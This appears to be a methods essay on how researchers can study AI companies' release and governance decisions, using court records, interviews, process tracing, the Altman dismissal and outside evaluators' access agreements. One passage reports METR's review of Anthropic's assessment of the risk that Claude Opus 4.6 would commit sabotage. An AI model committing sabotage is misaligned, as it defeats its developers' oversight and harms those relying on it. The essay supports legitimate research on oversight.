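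The later accounts are much simpler. Musk argued at trial that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported. OpenAI's other founders said he had known about the company's plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The records from 2017 complicate both stories. Musk knew that a for-profit company was a serious option, because he had negotiated over one. But Altman had also given him an assurance, and the structure discussed in 2017 was not the one OpenAI adopted in 2019 or had by 2023. The phrase "the company's plans" makes these structures sound like a single plan, which is easier to believe once you know how OpenAI developed.

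The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other. Brockman's journal is better evidence of his private doubts, since he wasn't writing it to persuade anyone, but it can't show what Musk knew unless Musk had read it. An entry also records what Brockman thought on one day, which may not have been his settled intention. Neither source can establish what Musk understood about OpenAI several years later.

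The accounts also fit each side's legal interests suspiciously well. Musk sued in August 2024, and the time limits were three years for the claim about the charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. If he had realised before those dates, his claims would have been too late. People can come to believe the version that helps them, so this doesn't mean anyone lied. But a researcher should give much less weight to either account than to a similar statement made before the lawsuit.

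Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported after two weeks of testimony that no single document had yet settled the matter. The judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. Even with emails, a private journal and most of the founders still alive, it was hard to establish what one person had understood.

### How a lawsuit selects documents

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails that it would never show a researcher. But lawyers look for documents that help them win, so the legal claims largely determine which ones become public. Before the trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule that Musk had no standing to sue over a charitable trust, that there was no trust for him to enforce, and that another claim was too late. During the trial, the two sides argued about whether OpenAI and Altman had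 "solicited" Musk's donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Emails about promises, donations and dates were therefore useful to both sides. Emails about why OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 would have mattered much less to them, although they would be very useful to someone studying release decisions.

Lawyers also choose which passages to quote. In January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts from Brockman's journal, complaining that Musk's side had taken parts of it out of context. Litigation has an advantage over an ordinary leak here, because the opponent often has the same document and a strong motive to point out what is missing. This safeguard doesn't help with a document that would embarrass both sides, or one that neither side considers relevant.

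Researchers should read the full exhibit, with the earlier messages in the thread, and record who filed it and what is redacted. They should also read the other side's response before drawing conclusions. If they can find only the sentence a lawyer quoted, they should say so.

A judge's written findings can help because they explain which witnesses were credible and why. The Oakland case has produced few such findings. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* says that the judge did not spend months writing her own report on the facts and the law. An appeal may also add little. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis from the University of Western Australia, predicts that an appeal court will consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

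Settlements can keep evidence private permanently. Apple, originally a defendant in the Texas case, left it in September 2026 after a confidential settlement. The court then refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A researcher has little chance of seeing an agreement that is withheld even from a party to the case. In Oakland, the mediator will tell the court only whether mediation took place and whether it resolved the dispute. The cases that companies settle early may be those with the most damaging documents, so the records that reach the public are unlikely to be typical.

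### Books and oral histories

Journalists often reach people who wouldn't talk to an academic. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, and on internal documents. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, draws on more than 250 interviews, including some with Altman. Few academic studies of a single company include nearly as many interviews.

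Journalists also work under different rules. Widner explains that her researchers ask interviewees for permission to quote them, while journalists don't want people with important information to act as censors. An executive can't soften a quotation in a journalist's book as easily as one in an academic paper, but may also have less protection.

The main limitation is that readers usually can't check anonymous accounts. A scene in which two founders argue may come from both of them, or from one colleague who heard about it a week later. Dialogue in quotation marks can look like a transcript when it is someone's memory of a conversation several years earlier. Two books that describe the same meeting may rely on the same person. Researchers should look up each important claim in the book's notes, and use unsupported scenes mainly to decide whom to interview and which documents to look for.

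Oral histories are recorded interviews that an archive keeps for later researchers, generally with the speaker's name and a full transcript. The Computer History Museum in California has a large collection from the computer industry. The transcript lets readers see the questions and judge whether the interviewer suggested the answer, which they can rarely do with a book based on interviews. But named speakers are likely to be more careful than anonymous ones, especially about colleagues who are still alive. Archives also tend to seek out well-known founders, so engineers who stayed only a few months may never be interviewed.

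Historians are sceptical of interviews conducted years after the event. Langley and Meziani quote Michael Rowlinson and colleagues, who class such interviews as testimony, which they call "notoriously unreliable". However, Langley and Meziani found in their own field that archives often gave a thin and "sanitized" chronology, and they needed witnesses to fill it in. Testimony may be the only evidence of a founding conversation that left no records.

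The best time to record an oral history is before people know which decisions will matter. An archive could interview reviewers soon after each major release and keep the recordings closed for ten years. However, a court could order the recordings released earlier, as happened with interviews from the Belfast Project.

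## Case studies and process tracing

A case study explains one event or organisation by combining documents, interviews and sometimes direct observation. It suits the release question, because each release has its own dates, people and pressures, but it can't show how often reviews change releases. In process tracing, the researcher tests the explanation by working out what evidence would exist if each rival explanation were true, and then looking for it.

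### What a case study adds to a story

An accurate account of a model launch may not explain its timing. To explain it, the researcher first has to define the case. "Safety at OpenAI" is too vague, but "the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, from the first test results to the announcement" has a beginning and an end. Widner suggests asking "This is a case of what?" before the interviews start. The decision could be a case of reviewers overriding a launch date, or of a company reacting to bad publicity. The answer affects which questions the researcher asks and which cases are useful for comparison.

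The researcher also needs rival explanations from the start, because almost any launch will produce some evidence that fits a favourite theory. Widner gives the example of a power-sharing cabinet whose factions became less hostile. Power-sharing may have helped, but people may also have been tired of war, or had better opportunities outside government and so less reason to stay in office.

The outcome should be observable. Widner breaks down the factions' "ability to work together" into observations such as how long it took to arrange a meeting and whether anyone started a fistfight. For a safety review, useful measures include how many days the launch moved and which safeguards the company added.

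A case study should use several kinds of evidence and state its scope. A study of one delayed model might support a claim about how OpenAI handled its most capable models in 2026, but it wouldn't support the same claim about Mistral.

### Generalising from a few cases

Robert Yin's textbook *Case Study Research*, first published in 1984, argues that a case study, like an experiment, generalises to a theory, whereas a survey generalises from a sample to a population. On this view, adding cases is more like repeating an experiment than surveying more people. To test the theory that reviews delay releases only where the reviewers report to the board, a researcher would study some companies with that arrangement, expecting delays, and others without it, expecting none.

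In an influential 1989 article, Kathleen Eisenhardt used cases mainly to build theories. She recommended studying four to ten cases and comparing them in pairs to reveal unexpected similarities and differences. She thought a theory based on fewer than four would probably be unconvincing, and that researchers would struggle to handle the data from more than ten. Gibb Dyer and Alan Wilkins replied in 1991 that comparing many cases leaves little room for the context that made classic single-case studies persuasive.

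Bent Flyvbjerg argued in 2006 that researchers can often generalise from a single case if they choose it well. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, so a single launch delayed by reviewers would disprove the claim that safety reviews never matter. He also recommended studying critical cases, which are those where a theory is especially likely or unlikely to hold. If reviewers can't delay a launch even at a company that gives them a veto and has little competition, they probably can't do so elsewhere.

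Flyvbjerg's approach is attractive because there are few frontier AI companies and even fewer would admit a researcher. But choosing a critical case requires knowing how the company works before studying it. A researcher might choose a company for its formal veto, not knowing that executives ignore it, and so study an ordinary case by mistake.

Researchers who study releases that companies announced they had delayed should also study at least one that launched on time. A critical review might precede every delay, but reviews might be just as critical before launches that go ahead on schedule.

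### Four tests of an explanation

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation by how much a researcher learns when it passes or fails each one. In the table, the explanation is that a safety review alone delayed a model, and the rival is that a shortage of computing power alone did.

| Test | Question about the evidence | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
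| Straw-in-the-wind | Did the reviewers work through the weekend before the planned launch? | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | Did the reviewers object before the company moved the date? | The explanation survives | The explanation fails |
| Smoking-gun | Did the executive who moved the date write that the objection was the reason? | Strong support | Little changes |
| Doubly decisive | Does a complete log of unresolved launch problems list the objection and nothing else? | The rival fails | The explanation fails |

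Doubly decisive evidence is rare, but a combination of tests can have a similar effect. If a hoop test rules out the shortage of computing power as the cause, several weak pieces of evidence that the review was the cause become more persuasive, provided there are no other plausible causes.

A test's category depends on what the researcher assumes. The hoop test in the table counts as one only if the researcher assumes that a review can't cause a delay before the reviewers object. But an executive who had heard that the tests were going badly might move the date in anticipation. If that is plausible, an early change of date is only weak evidence against the explanation.

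Missing evidence needs similar care, because its weight depends on how much of the record the researcher can search. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for evaluators of British higher education programmes, repeats the example of feeling for change in your pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that there is none, because the search covers everywhere the coins could be. Failing to find an email about the reviewers' objection would be similarly informative if the researcher had searched the company's complete archive, but not if they had searched only fifty pages of court exhibits.

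TASO also warns against rescuing an explanation by changing it each time the evidence is unfavourable. A researcher who switches from "the reviewers' report caused the delay" to "fear of the report caused it" should look for new evidence of that fear, such as a message sent before the report was ready.

### Putting odds on the evidence

Bayes' theorem can express the same reasoning in numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

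Prior odds compare how probable two explanations are before the researcher considers the evidence, and posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, prefer likelihood ratios to Van Evera's four tests, which sort evidence into types, because evidence varies by degree.

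As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that a review or a shortage of computing power delayed a model. In a memo from the time, a product manager complains that the reviewers have delayed the team by two weeks. The researcher judges this memo four times as likely if the review caused the delay than if the shortage did. Two interviewees then blame the review, and the researcher judges each statement twice as likely if the review was the cause.

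1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 16/17 ≈ 94%

Now suppose the second interviewee only heard the story from the first. After the first interview, the second is equally likely under both explanations, so its ratio is 1:

1 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 8/9 ≈ 89%

The mistake adds only five percentage points here, but its effect grows with the number of interviews. Five independent interviewees would raise the probability to over 99%, but if four of them were repeating the fifth, it would still be 89%.

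Fairfield and Charman point out that two pieces of evidence can be dependent even when neither caused the other. An interview in December can't have influenced a newspaper article from the previous May, but the interviewee may have read the article, or both may rely on the same official. They also recommend treating a statement as evidence that someone said it, rather than assuming it is true. A head of safety might credit the review regardless of what happened, so the likelihood ratio for that statement could be close to 1.

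Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy benefiting the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition accepted it because the president publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Government informants said they had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence 1,000 times more likely under Fairfield's explanation than if Chile's tradition of political consensus had produced the reform, since that tradition had existed all along.

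But the same evidence was only about twice as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under another rival explanation, that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose. The strength of evidence can therefore depend heavily on which rival it is tested against. Fairfield and Charman also treated similar statements by a former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because the two had probably discussed the reform.

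The calculation requires explanations that can't both be true, but causes can combine. Fairfield and Charman therefore define separate possibilities, such as "mainly the review", "both about equally" and "mainly the shortage". *2019 Addendum* (2019), a supplement to an earlier guide by David Collier, instead recommends considering more ways that rival explanations can relate to each other, including that they are compatible. For the release question, it helps to ask whether the model would have come out on time without the review. If the shortage would have delayed it by the same two weeks, the review didn't change the date, though it may still have improved the safeguards.

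### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Nobody can measure whether a memo is three, four or ten times as likely under one explanation as under another. Fairfield and Charman admit that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning such evidence into probabilities, and that assigning numbers can make ambiguous evidence look precise. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was also longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others.

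Zaks (2020) argues in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. One danger is that multiplying the ratios of several weak clues can produce a confident conclusion. Four circumstantial clues with a ratio of 2 each would also give 94%, even if none of them directly connected the review to the delay.

In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield defend Bayesian analysis as a useful approach. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, repeats Macartan Humphreys's argument that researchers have to judge the strength of evidence anyway, and Bayesian analysis makes those judgements visible. Someone who writes that a memo "strongly suggests" a conclusion has also weighed the evidence, but readers can't tell how much weight they gave it.

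This is a good reason to use numbers to compare judgements, but not to report 94% as though it were a measurement. The next table uses the same memo and interviews and changes only the starting probability.

| Probability before the evidence | Both interviewees independent | Second repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 64% | 47% |

In this example, the starting probability matters much more than whether the interviews are independent. A researcher who reports 94% and a critic who remains unconvinced might agree about every document and interview but disagree about how often reviews delay models. They would need evidence about other releases, because more interviews about this one might not settle the argument. Fairfield and Charman think that locating such disagreements is one of the best uses of the method.

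### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after nearly all of the company's employees had threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her account in video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit. Newsday reports that she said the dismissal had no single cause, and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said the process began when Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI co-founder, privately told her his concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of persistently lying and setting executives against one another. He has also said he regretted his part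 in the dismissal.

According to the Daily Journal, Altman testified that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal, and that the board had asked him to come back the next morning. Lopatto (2026), reporting live on his testimony, wrote that the board had refused to explain what it meant by a lack of candour.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

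| Evidence | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| The board's decision | Its announcement and former directors' testimony | A full record of its deliberations |
| WilmerHale's investigation | OpenAI's summary | The interviews and most of the documents behind it |
| Messages between executives | Those that came out in court or in the press | The complete correspondence |

One explanation for Altman's dismissal is that the directors no longer trusted what he told them. If so, they must have doubted his honesty before they dismissed him. The explanation passes that hoop test because of Sutskever's memo, but the memo doesn't rule out a power struggle among executives, since someone trying to remove Altman might have written the same thing. Sutskever's later regret doesn't settle the question either, because he may have changed his mind about Altman or only regretted the damage the dismissal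 caused.

Altman's point about being asked back is at best weak evidence against the trust explanation, which process tracing calls a "straw in the wind". Directors who thought he was dishonest would have had little reason to want him back, but investors and senior staff began pressing for his return almost at once, and that pressure could have led to the same invitation whatever the original reason for removing him.

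The most famous piece of evidence may be even less useful. Fortune reports that during the crisis Altman texted Mira Murati, a senior executive, to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "very bad". She wrote this as events unfolded, but she would probably have written the same thing whatever had caused the dismissal.

Another theory is that the directors acted to stop a particular dangerous product. If they had, Toner would have had a strong reason to say so, because it would have made a widely criticised decision look more responsible. Her statement that there was no single cause is therefore strong evidence against this theory, and WilmerHale's conclusion is also evidence against it.

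Safety may still have contributed to the loss of trust. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that Toner found it had approved only one. If that is right, safety reviews were among the things directors felt misled about, and the trust explanation overlaps with the safety explanation.

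Toner also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. If she is right, the board can't have reviewed the launch beforehand, so the claim that board oversight shaped the release fails a hoop test. Staff below the board may still have reviewed the product. Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with her recollection of events, so a message or minutes showing that the board was told about the launch beforehand would be valuable evidence.

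No public evidence is a smoking gun for any of these explanations. The best place to look for one would be the directors' messages to each other in the days before the vote. The trial was not designed to explain the board's decision. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Loss of trust is the best-supported explanation on the available evidence, although it leaves open which incidents mattered most to each director.

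### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Researchers with access to a company can watch events instead of reconstructing them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its AI governance. Such an audit compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles, in this case those AstraZeneca's board had published in November 2020.

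The researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, taking notes instead of recording. They watched employees prepare for the audit and then watched the outside auditors question them. This let the researchers compare what people said in interviews with what happened in meetings.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. It covered procedures and selected projects, but the auditors didn't test any AI systems. One employee was surprised that the discussions were about assumptions and paperwork, and couldn't see what this had to do with AI. When asked about the data behind one system, the same employee said that an outside partner held it and had not shared it.

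Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large company. AstraZeneca's business areas worked independently and understood risk differently. Researchers thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. People also disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager insisted that his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

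AstraZeneca gave staff examples of systems that its rules covered, without trying to define AI. This was practical, but the company still lacked a complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business areas to choose which projects to examine closely. The areas may have chosen their better-run projects.

The audit also changed behaviour before it started, by prompting managers to discuss the ethical principles with their teams and giving business areas a reason to improve their procedures. An outsider who read only the auditors' final report would have missed this and might have underestimated the audit's effect.

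The study is good evidence of how such an audit works and what hinders it. It can't establish whether the audit made any AI system safer, and Mökander and Floridi explicitly chose to describe challenges rather than measure effects. To answer the release question, they would have needed to record the plans for each system before the audit and compare them with what the company later used.

AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate. He and Floridi disclose this and describe the steps they took to remain independent, including agreeing clear boundaries with the company. They consider AstraZeneca highly representative of large firms that have adopted AI principles. It may be representative in difficulties such as coordinating independent departments, but a drug company with long-established safety procedures is a poor guide to how a frontier AI company decides to release its main product.

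### What rich archives allow

Two studies of government organisations show what researchers can do with far better records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission had collected more than 122,000 pages of documents, and official investigators had interviewed over 160 people.

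The usual explanation for the Challenger launch was that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan initially suspected this too. If it were true, the records should have contained clear violations. Some managers had "waived" launch restrictions, which sounded like misconduct, but she found that a waiver was a formal NASA procedure with its own requirements. In her account, the managers had largely followed the rules.

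Vaughan then traced earlier decisions about the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals after flights, investigated it and judged the risk acceptable. Each decision made the next one easier to justify. She called this process the "normalization of deviance".

Records from the final night alone would not have revealed the gradual acceptance of risk. Similarly, an AI company's reviewers could follow the rules in every review while comparing each model with the last and accepting a little more risk each time. A researcher would need the reviews of several successive models to notice the increase.

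Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two theories. One is that well-designed organisations can operate dangerous technology very safely. The other, associated with Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, so its nuclear forces looked like a difficult case for Perrow's theory.

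That record alone could not decide between the theories, because a serious accident might be inevitable in the long run and still not have happened yet. Sagan therefore used declassified documents and interviews to look for near misses. In one incident during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

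Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory more than the good safety record suggested. An AI company with a clean record may likewise have effective reviews, or it may have been lucky. Records of models that were almost released with a serious flaw would help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

The freedom-of-information laws that helped Sagan do not cover private AI companies, and no public inquiry has assembled an archive on their release decisions like the one on Challenger. Even good archives have gaps. Sagan argued that military organisations had reasons to hide their mistakes, so he probably found only some of the near misses that occurred.

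## Access by agreement: embedded researchers and outside assessors

Researchers have no legal right to sit in on a frontier AI company's release decisions, so they need the company's agreement. They can work there, visit as ethnographers (researchers who observe people in their own setting, often for months), or assess the company as independent evaluators. In all three roles, they see things that documents and interviews rarely reveal. But the company chooses whom to admit and usually has some control over what they publish, so readers need to know the terms of access to judge the findings.

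| Route | What the researcher sees | Who can stop publication | What the researcher depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Daily work in their own part of the company | The employer, through the employment contract | A salary, a career and colleagues' goodwill |
| Visiting ethnographer | The meetings and people that the host makes available | It depends on the agreement, but the host can end the visit at any time | Continued access, and sometimes the host's money |
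| Independent assessor | The models, documents and staff covered by the agreement | Some companies can block the report, while others can only remove certain facts | An invitation to come back |

### The employee who does research

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call their method insider action research, in which a member of an organisation studies a process there while helping to change it. In November 2025 Jarvers, the AI Governance Officer at a start-up, ran a 90-minute workshop for three of its AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner. He presented 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. Three small groups wrote down what the company already did about them and suggested improvements, and then everyone placed the suggestions on a chart of effort against impact. Participants answered a survey before and after the workshop. An outside co-facilitator kept separate notes,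 looking for moments of insight or resistance that Jarvers might miss while presenting.

The team liked requirements that helped users or developers. Logging scored well because it would also let engineers trace the errors that customers reported. The team rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, and developers described the benefits of documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources.

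An outside interviewer might have heard similar complaints, but would have found it harder to learn what happened next. Jarvers turned the suggestions into tickets in the company's project management system and tracked three of them. One led to an audit of whether the product told users they were dealing with AI. The audit found that the product already did, so the only work left was to document this.

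The study's weakness is that Jarvers designed the workshop, presented it and helped to judge whether it had worked. One participant wrote afterwards that governance seemed less like a "necessary evil". That is encouraging, but the participant had just spent 90 minutes with the colleague responsible for governance. The complaints are more convincing because nobody would have made them to please him. The co-facilitator could correct Jarvers's reading of the discussion but couldn't prevent his colleagues from softening what they said out of politeness.

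An employee of a frontier company could answer the release question very well by recording the planned launch date before a review and then the reasons people gave for any change. But the employer could forbid publication, and confidentiality duties usually outlast the job. Someone whose team ran the review would also have an interest in showing that it mattered.

### The visiting ethnographer

Ethnographers usually work for universities, so they are less likely to lose their jobs over an unflattering finding. Their main problem is getting access. The sociologist Robert Jackall, who studied how managers make ethical decisions for his book *Moral Mazes* (1988), was turned away by 36 companies before any agreed to admit him.

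Watching people can reveal things they wouldn't say in an interview. For *Engineering Culture* (1992), Gideon Kunda spent about a year at a large technology company he called "Tech". Managers promoted an official culture, and employees could recite it, but many also joked about it and kept their distance from it. A researcher who relied on interviews to study an AI company's safety culture might likewise hear only the official version.

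Fieldwork can also show that a policy is less fixed than it looks from outside. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that Ruster and Davis's fieldwork with three AI start-ups found that principles and practices developed together. Someone who compares a company's conduct with its written policy may therefore think staff are ignoring a policy that they are still working out.

In 2019, before OpenAI became famous, it let the journalist Karen Hao spend three days at its office. She published a critical profile in *MIT Technology Review* the following year, and has said that OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Even a writer with full editorial freedom depends on the company's goodwill, because the company can withdraw its cooperation after publication. An academic who needs to return several times has even more reason to soften criticism in the first paper.

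For the release question, an ethnographer would ideally attend the meetings where reviewers present their results and see who listens to objections and who dismisses them. Reviewers may be guarded at first, so it helps to stay for several releases, until people are used to the visitor.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the most useful example of access terms, because it describes their weaknesses as well as their strengths. METR assessed how the participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) used AI internally between 16 February and 16 March, and did not tie the assessment to any model release.

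Each of the four companies first gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, including how the company used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, made minor edits in response to their comments, and published the report on 19 May.

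The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. But the companies still decided whether their confidential information could be published, so METR could publish a conclusion but not always the evidence for it.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, without any note in the text. That may be reasonable in a report about risk, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the report to study governance. A company could remove the name of the executive who made a decision, or the date of a meeting, and the report might not mention it because the detail might not affect METR's conclusions.

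Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. A company could therefore have read its private report, disliked it and withdrawn. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether any others started, or which ones, so they can't estimate what a company's silence means.

METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected both the design of the pilot and its judgement during it. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher would leave out an indefensible claim anyway, but the report would be biased in the companies' favour if equally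 weak claims that flattered them stayed in.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness is a reason to trust them more. But the pilot shows that an assessor can depend on companies for more than money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Access also limits what its staff can say elsewhere. METR tells them to base any comments about AI developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgements outside official publications. An employee who has read a company's safety reviews and thinks they are worthless may therefore have to stay quiet, even though a critic who has never visited the company is free to say so.

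### What an auditor can conclude about governance

How much an outsider can conclude depends on how much they saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how far people can rely on an audit. The levels cover governance, models and computing hardware, but the table includes only governance.

| Level | Evidence about governance | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
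|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited (weeks to a few months) | Organisation chart, written statements by the company, interviews with key staff | The documents for one system have no glaring conflict with stated policy | Staff may not do what the documents say |
| 2: moderate (months) | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, interviews across departments | The company followed its procedures in the cases examined | Other cases may differ, and the company may be hiding something |
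| 3: high (several years) | Any record or relevant employee, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | The company's account of its governance is very likely to be true | Several people may be colluding in a sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high (continuous) | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | The account holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | The company may use a method of evasion that nobody foresaw |

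The step from the first level to the second matters most for studying decoupling, because a first-level auditor relies largely on the company's account of what its staff do. One sample conclusion at the second level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

That still wouldn't answer the release question, because a company can follow its release procedure perfectly and still launch every model on the planned date with the planned safeguards. To find out whether the review made a difference, an auditor would need to know what the plan was before the review started. A third-level auditor could learn this by seeing decisions as they happen, and a second-level auditor could ask for dated copies of the launch plan. Neither would need access to the model itself.

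Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by mid-year, given some investment. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

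Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they might benefit if audits became common. But some of the recommendations would also restrict auditors. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new role, and at the third level the audited company could not pay for the audit. The paper also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, whereas METR's pilot let companies leave without anyone knowing.

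### Comparing the private and public versions

An assessor who reads a confidential document can tell the public whether the published version is a fair summary. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR reviewed the version it originally received, of 11 February, and a revised version of 3 March. It published both reviews and advised readers to use the first review. Without that review, outsiders would probably never see the criticism that METR made before Anthropic revised the text.

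METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore can't have affected the decision to release the model, though it may have influenced how Anthropic wrote its later reports.

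In a later case, a public statement was accurate but incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small, but outsiders could not have noticed it without access to the private version.

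According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy requires an independent third party to review a risk report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The company therefore helps to decide when its own redactions need checking. Its voluntary arrangements with METR have gone further than the policy requires.

### The pledges of September 2026

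A company that supports outside scrutiny in general can still turn down a particular assessor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

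The negotiations were mainly about what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters article syndicated by NDTV, quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic became more flexible.

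Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing what was removed.

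Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding privileged information matters most for the release question. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, and that it compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison works for daily access but not for independence, because a bank doesn't choose its regulator and can't dismiss the inspectors.

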